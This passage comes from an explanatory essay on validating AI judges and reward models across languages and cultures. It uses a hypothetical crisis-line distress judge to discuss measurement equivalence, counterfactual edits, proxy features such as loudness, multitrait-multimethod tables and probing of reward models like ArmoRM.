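Within each language, the judge's scores have a correlation of 1.0 with distress, so it ranks every caller correctly. Yet 30 in every 100 English callers reach a counsellor at once, compared with 10 in every 100 Korean callers. Another 20 in every 100 Korean callers do not get through at once, though they are just as distressed as English callers who do.

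Local labels may not reveal the problem. If Korean annotators give a 4 to voices that English-speaking annotators would give a 5, because they use the scale more sparingly, the judge's scores will match the Korean labels exactly. Premise A is then very well supported, and the labels concern the same attribute, but the annotators rated it on a shifted scale.

Real judges of text have shifts like this, although in the opposite direction for languages with less text online. Zhou, Resck and colleagues found that correcting each language's scores by its own constant reduced the gap between languages in the share of answers that passed a common cut-off by 60.9 per cent on average. The rest remained partly because scores were more spread out in some languages than in others, and partly because the effect of language varied between answers. Newer judges had gaps too. On safety questions, the highest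 and lowest pass rates among languages differed by 19.6 percentage points for GPT-4.1-mini and 32.7 for Qwen3-32B.

Adding a constant may not be enough to correct scores when loadings are unequal. Suppose the Korean score is 1.5 + 0.5 × distress. A caller at 5 then gets a 4, and adding one point to every Korean score correctly puts her at the cut-off. But a Korean caller at 7, the top of the scale, gets only a 6 after the correction, so a queue ordered by score places her level with English callers who are less distressed.

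It is also hard to tell whether a judge's scores have shifted. The standard tests of equivalence need several items, and a judge often gives only one number. If Korean callers score a point lower on average, the judge may be underrating them, or the callers may really be calmer. Zhou, Resck and colleagues could separate these explanations because they used translations of the same answers, so the quality of the content should have been about the same in every language, but a tone of voice can't be translated in this way.

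Statistical adjustment alone does not solve this. *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges* (2026) found that rankings from a panel of five AI judges varied across seven languages, and introduced a correction that put all seven rankings in the same order. The paper acknowledges that the correction cannot show whether a difference was a bias or a real strength in one language. The correction also does not show that the corrected scores are right. If Korean callers really were calmer, making the two averages equal would create an error.

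### Who supplies the local labels

Local labels usually come from speakers' intentions, local listeners, or categories translated from another language. These sources can disagree about the same recording, so a judge may agree with one but not another.

Experiments with actors treat the intended emotion as the right answer. If a Korean actor tries to sound frightened, "frightened" is correct even if most Koreans think she sounds sad. This standard is definite and doesn't depend on the listeners' biases, but the researcher chooses which emotions to request, and an actor may perform a stereotype that differs from how frightened people really sound. *Vocal communication across cultures*, a review, notes that researchers have hardly studied how cultures differ in producing emotional sounds, as opposed to perceiving them. It also suggests that deliberate expressions may be harder to understand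 across distant cultures than spontaneous ones. Gendron and colleagues had no recordings of Himba voices, so their experiments could not show whether the Himba have vocal categories that Western listeners miss. Sauter and colleagues did play Himba sounds to English listeners, who recognised the basic emotions in them, but the researchers had chosen in advance which emotions to test.

Local listeners provide a better standard if the score is supposed to reflect how a voice sounds to people nearby. Borsboom wanted the attribute itself to cause the score, so for him their ratings would be only a step towards measuring what the caller feels. Local listeners can also make the same mistakes as the judge, such as hearing quiet despair as calm. The caller's own account would bring the team closer to her feelings, but she too would have to put them into a word or a number, and she might not want to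 admit how bad she feels.

Translated categories are the easiest to obtain and the most likely to make premise C false. They can enter a test even when every annotator is local, because someone has to choose the questions the annotators answer. For example, a panel in Seoul that rates "distress" on a form translated from English is making local judgements about a category taken from English.

Researchers can adapt their examples to local life while keeping the same category. *Chapter 13* of an online textbook on emotion describes the stories that Sauter and colleagues used for achievement. The English version is about a job offer, and the Himba version is about killing a lion. The adaptation makes the situation familiar to both groups, but it doesn't show whether the Himba think of success at a hunt and success in finding work as occasions for the same emotion, or whether they would normally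 express that emotion with a cheer.

### Agreement with an imported category

In Hoemann and colleagues' experiment, the category *lajja* clearly failed to carry over to other cultures. The word comes from India and refers to a respectful or playful kind of shame that people there experience as pleasant. Most listeners elsewhere thought the story for it described something unpleasant and failed the comprehension check. Only 12 Hadza, 10 American and no Chinese listeners remained in the analysis of lajja. Among the 12 Hadza who passed, 8 chose the expected sound more often than chance.

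If someone reported only this last figure, lajja would look fairly well understood among the Hadza, because the people who divided up the emotions differently were no longer in the sample. The same could happen with distress if a team removes annotators who disagree with answers prepared in English. Agreement among the remaining annotators would rise, and so might the judge's agreement with them, because the team had removed the evidence of a different concept.

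Agreement can also be high without any filtering. Suppose a community has separate words for two states that an English speaker would call distress, and no word that covers both. One is a fear that calls for company, and the other is a grief that calls for being left alone. A team translates its question as "Is this person suffering?" and collects 200 recordings, of which 50 express the fear, 50 express the grief and 100 express neither. Local listeners answer yes for all the fear and grief recordings and no for the rest, and the judge agrees with them on 190 of the 200.

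The judge's 95 per cent agreement is real and may be all the team needs to find people who are suffering. But the test does not show that the community would want different responses to the two states, because the form had no place to record the difference. If the crisis line calls back everyone with a high score, half of those calls will go to people who wanted to be left alone.

The mismatch can also affect only a few recordings. Suppose the translator instead chooses the word for fear, and the grief accounts for only 10 of the 200 recordings. Local listeners will answer no for all ten, while a judge of the English concept will answer yes. If the judge agrees with the listeners on the other 190, it will again score 95 per cent. The ten disagreements will probably look like ordinary errors unless someone listens to those recordings and notices that they all express grief.

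Free naming is better for discovering such differences because listeners can use their own categories. It would have revealed the two words in the invented community, just as it revealed that the Himba often describe what a person is doing before they describe a feeling. But people may recognise more than they think to mention, and someone still has to decide whether a local word matches an English one. A team could use free naming first to find out which categories people use, then write the fixed questions in those terms.

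### When partial equivalence is enough

A developer might object that this standard is far too strict. Hardly any two groups use words in exactly the same way, yet people understand each other across cultures well enough to comfort a stranger. For many purposes, a judge doesn't need to meet the full standard either.

Someone who only needs to choose the best of several Korean answers can ignore the intercept, because it is the same for all of them, and the loading too as long as it is positive. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, who used their English-trained reward model in just this way, found that the averages and spreads of its scores were similar across languages. (Similar averages would not prove equal intercepts, since the answers themselves may have been better in some languages.)

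Researchers who compare groups' averages also accept partial equivalence. *Parent-Adolescent Discrepancies in Perceiving Parental Psychological Control and Autonomy Support* could not establish equal intercepts between parents and their children for all its questions. It let some intercepts differ and based the comparison on the rest, citing advice that two questions with equal intercepts for each attribute can be enough. It also cites a simulation in which comparisons remained unbiased when up to 80 per cent of the questions differed.

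Partial equivalence is therefore a reasonable standard for comparing groups on a questionnaire, but it helps less with a judge that gives one score, because no other questions can serve as an anchor. Also, the adjustment applies to each group's estimated average, so a crisis line that acts on individual callers' raw scores would not benefit unless it corrected those scores too.

Partial equivalence also requires the construct to be at least roughly the same in both languages. If the Korean labels measure agitation, a judge that ranks Korean callers exactly as the labels do will still put quiet, desperate people at the back of the queue, even if Korean callers are never compared with English ones. But if the labels capture what the crisis line cares about and Korean callers have their own queue, shifting all their scores by one point will not change who gets help first.

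## Tests that separate the concept from its proxies

A judge that puts quiet, desperate callers at the back of the queue can still pass tests in any number of languages whose speakers shout when they are desperate. To find the fault, a team has to check how the score changes when only distress or only loudness changes. The most direct way to do this is to edit the material.

### Edits in both directions

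Chen and colleagues asked AI graders whether scientific claims overreach their evidence, then made small edits to the claims. As an invented example, suppose the evidence supports the claim that a drug may shorten colds in people over 60. Changing "people over 60" to "adults" makes the claim overreach, and so does deleting "may". Rewriting the sentence in a more formal style should make no difference. The researchers describe each grader by two probabilities:

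S = P(verdict stays the same, after an edit that leaves the construct unchanged)

R = P(verdict changes, after an edit that changes the construct)

Surface stability (S) and construct sensitivity (R) can vary independently. A grader that gives every claim the same verdict scores S = 1 and R = 0, while one that reverses its verdict after any edit scores S = 0 and R = 1. A grader that ignores the text and changes its verdict at random 5 per cent of the time scores S = 0.95 and R = 0.05, so R is evidence of sensitivity only if it clearly exceeds 1 − S.

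A language model wrote the edits, and a model from another family checked them. For each of 478 pairs, three people then independently judged which version claimed more than the evidence allowed, without knowing which one had been edited. Human judgments were needed because a change that a model missed might otherwise be recorded as no change. Seven graders from seven companies then graded each claim. For each grader, the researchers chose a cut-off between verdicts that kept S at 0.90 or above, since a grader can otherwise get a higher R just by changing its verdict more readily.

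On average, S was 0.945 and R was 0.319. The graders therefore revised their verdicts far more often after real changes than after cosmetic ones, but they still missed about two-thirds of the real changes.

| Edit | Verdicts that changed (%) |
|---|---|
| *Leaves the claim the same* | |
| Formatting | 2.9 |
| More formal style | 5.3 |
| Order of clauses | 8.4 |
| *Makes the claim overreach* | |
| Stronger quantifier ("some" to "all") | 44.5 |
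| Extension to a neighbouring field | 44.5 |
| Removal of a stated condition | 37.9 |
| One observation restated as a general rule | 35.8 |
| Wider population | 29.9 |
| Added intensifier ("substantially") | 23.5 |
| Removal of a hedge | 21.0 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest R, at 0.561, with an S of 0.917. Llama 4 Scout had an S of 0.979 but an R of only 0.093. A test of surface stability alone would have ranked Llama 4 Scout higher, although that model missed nine out of ten of the changes it should have detected. The graders' weakness with missing hedges resembles reward models' bias towards confident answers.

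These figures come from a single construct, and most of the seven graders were small, inexpensive models, so the best current models may do better. The items were all in English. The researchers also had to drop both kinds of edit that lengthened a sentence, because the three annotators could not agree well enough on whether such edits left the claim unchanged. The high average S therefore doesn't cover length, which is one of the proxies most likely to work in every language. Two planned checks, on whether repeated votes or a panel of graders would raise R, were not run. (The abstract also reports how the two main kinds of overreach respond to a demand for accuracy, but the paper itself lists that experiment as unmeasured.)

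A construct edit can also introduce a surface clue, such as a change in length. Edits that widened a claim usually lengthened it slightly, and edits that strengthened it usually shortened it slightly. Chen and colleagues checked that the graders' scores depended little on length, and anyone who edits voices will need a similar check. A team can easily make a recording louder or add traffic noise. To change the distress, it could ask a speaker to say one sentence twice, once calmly and once in despair, and then adjust both recordings to the same loudness.

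Whether a judge should react to the volume edit depends on whether the team wants to measure how distressed callers sound or how distressed they are. R as defined counts a change in the wrong direction as a success, so for a distress score it would be better to count only changes in the same direction as the distress.

### Settings where the proxy fails

Edits test only the proxies someone has thought of, and edited recordings may sound unnatural. A team can also look for places where distress and loudness don't normally occur together. In the earlier calculation, the probability that the judge measures the concept could not exceed about 46 per cent, however many ordinary languages the judge succeeded in.

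Suppose the team tests its judge in a community where people lower their voices when they are desperate and raise them when they celebrate. A judge that measures distress might have a nine in ten chance of passing, and one that measures loudness a one in ten chance. A single pass would then multiply the odds of distress over loudness by nine. If loudness is the only travelling proxy, the probability that the judge measures distress would rise from 46 to 89 per cent.

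A judge of distress may pass less often than nine times in ten, since one trained on English voices has probably had few examples of quiet distress. If it would pass only six times in ten, a pass still raises the probability that the judge measures distress to 84 per cent. A failure lowers it to 28 per cent, which is far from a refutation. The team should therefore also test recordings from the same community in which distressed people are loud. If the judge fails on those too, it may be unable to process the language.

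The larger weakness is that a setting exposes only the proxies whose link to the concept it reverses. Suppose loudness accounts for half of the probability assigned to proxies that carry across languages and cultures, and the rest is assigned to features such as uneven breathing, which also accompany quiet despair. Passing the test once then raises the probability that the judge measures the concept from 46 to only 61 per cent. The team would need another setting to test for breathing, perhaps recordings of people who have just climbed the stairs.

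Before choosing a culture for its reputation for reserve, the team has to confirm with local speakers and listeners that distress there really is quiet, because the reputation may be only a stereotype. The team may not need another culture at all. *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) notes that hot anger and happiness are usually loud and high-pitched, while sadness and calm are quiet. English recordings of people cheering and of people in quiet despair would already reverse the usual link between loudness and distress. Similarly, a developer who suspects that a reward model scores answers by their length could test it in English, on questions to which a short answer is better, before paying for a Korean translation.

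### Distress and arousal in each language

A judge that passes these tests may still respond to something broader than distress. A multitrait-multimethod table for each language can show whether it does. The judge's distress score should correlate more strongly with local ratings of distress than with local ratings of arousal.

Few researchers run tests of this kind on language models. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) examined 50 tasks in which researchers had used a language model to measure something. For 38 tasks, the researchers checked whether the results agreed with another measure of the same thing. They reported no validation for 8 tasks, and for 28 of the other 42 they checked only one aspect of validity.

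*Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes a multitrait-multimethod table for language models in which a change of language is one of the methods. If a model understands an idiom when asked about it in English but not in Bengali, the paper concludes that the model lacks "cross-lingual discriminant validity". In Campbell and Fiske's terms, this is a failure of *convergent* validity, because it concerns one trait measured in two ways. A discriminant test needs a second trait in each language. Stability across languages is also the wrong aim for a construct that depends on culture, because the right verdict may differ between cultures.

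*AI Assisted Economics Measurement From Survey* (2026) adds a useful step. It treats a high correlation between supposedly different constructs as a sign of contamination, then tests whether a measure contributes anything beyond the one it overlaps with. The invented English table shows how this works. The judge's distress and arousal scores correlated at 0.88 with each other, and at 0.62 and 0.66 with listeners' ratings of distress. The correlation between the distress score and the distress ratings that remains after adjusting both for the arousal score is

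(0.62 − 0.88 × 0.66) / √((1 − 0.88²)(1 − 0.66²)) ≈ 0.11

The distress score therefore adds almost nothing beyond the arousal score, even though 0.62 looked good. The team could repeat the calculation in Korean with Korean ratings.

This test is much more informative in languages whose listeners rate distress and arousal differently. Suppose a judge responds only to arousal and correlates at 0.74 with arousal ratings. Its expected correlation with distress ratings is 0.74 multiplied by the correlation between the two sets of ratings. If listeners' distress and arousal ratings correlate at 0.90, the judge's expected correlation with distress is 0.67, and it will appear to measure distress. If they correlate at only 0.30, the expected correlation falls to 0.22. The team should collect the human ratings first and give the most weight to communities whose listeners clearly separate the two attributes.

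The choice of recordings can distort the comparison. If the Korean recordings vary widely in arousal but little in distress, even a good judge will appear to follow arousal. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows a similar effect with a standard reliability coefficient. In simulations of a judge that erred on 4.72 per cent of its verdicts, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers varied in quality. A team should report the spread of distress and arousal in each language next to its correlations.

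Passing a discriminant test rules out confusion only with the attributes in the table. A judge that separates distress from arousal may still confuse distress with physical pain or fear.

### Predicting the drop in advance

We might expect a judge that measures distress to lose accuracy where human listeners do, for instance more in distant cultures than in similar ones, and more on speech than on sobs and screams. A judge that actually measures loudness should do well on loud panic everywhere and badly on quiet despair, even in English.

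The team can turn this into a test by writing down the expected drop for each culture and each kind of recording before running the judge. Published experiments give rough figures. For example, Dutch listeners lost a quarter of their above-chance accuracy with Korean voices. But those experiments used different recordings and emotions, so the team would get a better prediction by playing the test recordings to English-speaking listeners who know none of the languages and measuring how much accuracy they lose.

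Before measuring anything, Chen and colleagues predicted that graders would notice 57 per cent of edits that widened a claim and 24 per cent of edits that strengthened it, a gap of 33 points. They also stated that a gap below 10 points would refute their view that graders treat the two kinds of edit differently. The measured figures were 38 and 26 per cent, a gap of 12 points. This was just above the threshold, but only about a third of the gap they had predicted. Readers can see this only because the researchers published their original numbers.

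A judge is unlikely to match a predicted pattern by luck. If its losses in five cultures were unrelated to the prediction, they would fall in exactly the predicted order one time in 120. The team must also write down what a judge of loudness would do, because the test can't distinguish it from a judge of the intended concept if both would produce the same pattern.

One weakness of this test is that the judge may share English-speaking listeners' mistakes, because the team trained it to reproduce their ratings. If those listeners rely too heavily on loudness, a matching pattern of losses would confirm that the judge does too. Conversely, a judge that measures distress may lose less than the listeners do because its base model can process Korean. A mismatch is therefore a reason to investigate, and should count heavily against the judge only when it resembles the pattern predicted for a known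 proxy.

### Inside the judge

Researchers with access to a judge's internal workings can look for the concept there, usually with a probe, a simple model trained to predict an attribute from a network's internal activity. *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (2026) used probes on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a general model that accepts audio. The probes detected the speaker's pain in the model's early processing of the sound, but the pain did not show up in the model's answers. *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (2026) cites similar findings for other vocal cues. A probe that finds distress inside a judge therefore doesn't show that distress affects the score.

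A probe is also a small learned judge, so it too can rely on proxies. In the recordings of pain, loudness and pitch were among the acoustic features most strongly associated with pain, so the probes might have been detecting only loudness. The researchers altered the audio to see what the probes depended on, and found that they relied mainly on pauses and the balance of high and low frequencies, and to a lesser extent on loudness and pitch.

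Some judges give separate, labelled scores. ArmoRM, a reward model that Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, gives each answer 19 scores with names such as helpfulness, correctness, verbosity and honesty. A second network uses the prompt to set how much each one counts towards the final score. Most of the scores were highly correlated with verbosity. The researchers subtracted enough of the verbosity score from each to bring the correlation to zero on a reference dataset, but it may not be zero on Korean answers.

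An informal audit in 2026 examined whether ArmoRM's labels are accurate. Its most useful test used pairs of answers whose human ratings differed clearly on one of five scales and little on the other four. On pairs that differed in verbosity, ArmoRM's verbosity score was higher for the more verbose answer 95 per cent of the time. On pairs that differed in helpfulness, its helpfulness score was higher for the more helpful answer only 67 per cent of the time, and four of its other scores did better. Across a separate set of 1,600 answers, the helpfulness and correctness scores correlated at 0.94. The verbosity label seems accurate, while the helpfulness label describes something much less specific.

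The audit has three limitations. Several of the names it uses, including "engagement" and "depth", are not in Wang and colleagues' list of objectives, so some of its results may belong to scores with different labels. It also presents the five-scale ratings as independent evidence, although ArmoRM learned from an earlier dataset with the same five scales. Finally, it reports that a simple probe could recover every score from the model's final internal state, but this was almost inevitable because ArmoRM calculates each score as a weighted sum of that state.

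ArmoRM would allow a better test. It has one helpfulness score learned from the ratings of American annotators and another learned from GPT-4's ratings. It also has a correctness score from the annotators and a truthfulness score from GPT-4, which Wang and colleagues consider quite similar. These four scores make a small multitrait-multimethod table. If the labels are accurate, the two helpfulness scores should agree with each other more closely than either agrees with correctness or truthfulness, in Korean as well as in English.

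To find out what drives a reward model's score, researchers have to intervene on its components. The final score is the sum of the components' contributions, but the largest contributors do not necessarily have the largest effect when changed. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) tested this on ArmoRM and a Skywork reward model by replacing each component's activity on a better answer with its activity on a worse one. For one Skywork pair, replacing the component with the largest contribution (5.60 points) had almost no effect, while replacing a first-layer component with an unremarkable contribution moved the score by 30.31 points. Across components, the rank correlation between contribution and effect averaged −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM. Nadaf ran this comparison on only three pairs per model, but the results give clear reason not to infer a component's effect from its contribution.

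Interventions can mislead too. Nadaf also identified internal directions for six concepts and added each to the Skywork model's activity. The "confidence" direction raised the score by 0.77 points per unit and the "hedging" direction by 0.71. Since hedging is roughly the opposite of confidence, the two directions probably shared a more general feature that raises the score.

For the distress judge, the team could find an internal direction that tracks loudness, remove it, and check whether the scores still track distress. This may not work for every proxy, since Fein and colleagues found that simple linear changes of this kind work on some biases in reward models but not others. People outside the company also can't run this test on a closed commercial model.

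### A study of the distress judge

These methods offset some of one another's weaknesses, so the team should combine them. It could recruit 60 speakers and 40 listeners from each of three communities: English speakers, Koreans, and a community where a pilot study has confirmed that desperate people usually go quiet. Listeners from all three would rate every recording, so that the team could tell unclear recordings from unfamiliar ones. The team would also train two comparison judges from the same base model, one on Korean ratings and one on ratings from the quiet community, to help show whether a failure comes from the base model or from the English training.

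Each speaker says one emotionally neutral sentence in five ways: calmly, and with loud distress, quiet distress, loud anger and loud joy. The microphone and the room stay the same. Because acted distress may be a stereotype, the team adds real calls, with the callers' consent, recorded before and after somebody helped them.

The judge then has to pick the more distressed of two recordings by the same speaker, so differences between speakers' ordinary voices don't affect the choice. The table shows the percentage of pairs that two imaginary judges would get right, one responding only to loudness and the other only to valence. A perfect judge of distress would score 100% in every row.

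| Distressed recording | Wrong option | Loudness only | Valence only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loud | Calm | 100 | 100 |
| Loud | Loud joy | 50 | 100 |
| Loud | Loud anger | 50 | 50 |
| Quiet | Loud joy | 0 | 100 |
| Quiet | Loud anger | 0 | 50 |

Many ordinary tests resemble the top row, where both imaginary judges judge every pair correctly. With 60 pairs per row in each community, a judge that guessed at random would rarely get more than 63 per cent right.

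To create the local labels, a separate group of local people first describes the recordings in their own words. Local researchers write the rating questions in those terms, with two scales if people distinguish two states that English calls distress. The 40 listeners then rate distress and arousal, and the team keeps the ratings of those who disagree with the majority. It also records what each speaker was trying to express. *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) compares intended and perceived emotions as training targets for otherwise identical models, and the team should report its results against both kinds of label.

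For the edits, the team copies each recording and changes the volume or adds traffic noise. It also pairs each speaker's calm and distressed versions at equal loudness. Local listeners confirm which edits changed the distress. The team then calculates S and R separately in each language, treating a score of 5 or more as a verdict to send the caller straight to a counsellor.

A test should also report separately how often the judge misses distress and how often it finds distress that isn't there. In Zhu's experiment, a grader with an overall error rate of 4.72 per cent credited answers with 10.4 per cent of the points they lacked and rejected only 0.1 per cent of the points they contained. A crisis line could tolerate some false alarms but very few missed callers, and an overall error rate doesn't distinguish between the two.

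Before running the judge, the team publishes its predictions. For example:

- In English, the judge gets at least 80 per cent right in every row of the table.
- In the other two communities, its losses are within 10 points of those of English-speaking listeners on the same recordings.
- In all three, its distress score follows ratings of distress more closely than ratings of arousal.
- In all three, R exceeds 1 − S by at least 0.3, counting only changes in the right direction.

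A narrow miss on one of these would call for more data. The result in the fourth row of the table should count decisively against the judge. There, the judge usually picks the loud, joyful recording over the quiet, distressed one, while local listeners and the locally trained judge usually pick correctly. If this happens only in the quiet community, the judge has learned an English way of sounding distressed and may still be useful for English callers. If it also happens in English, the judge was measuring loudness or something close to it from the start, however well its scores agreed with Korean ratings.
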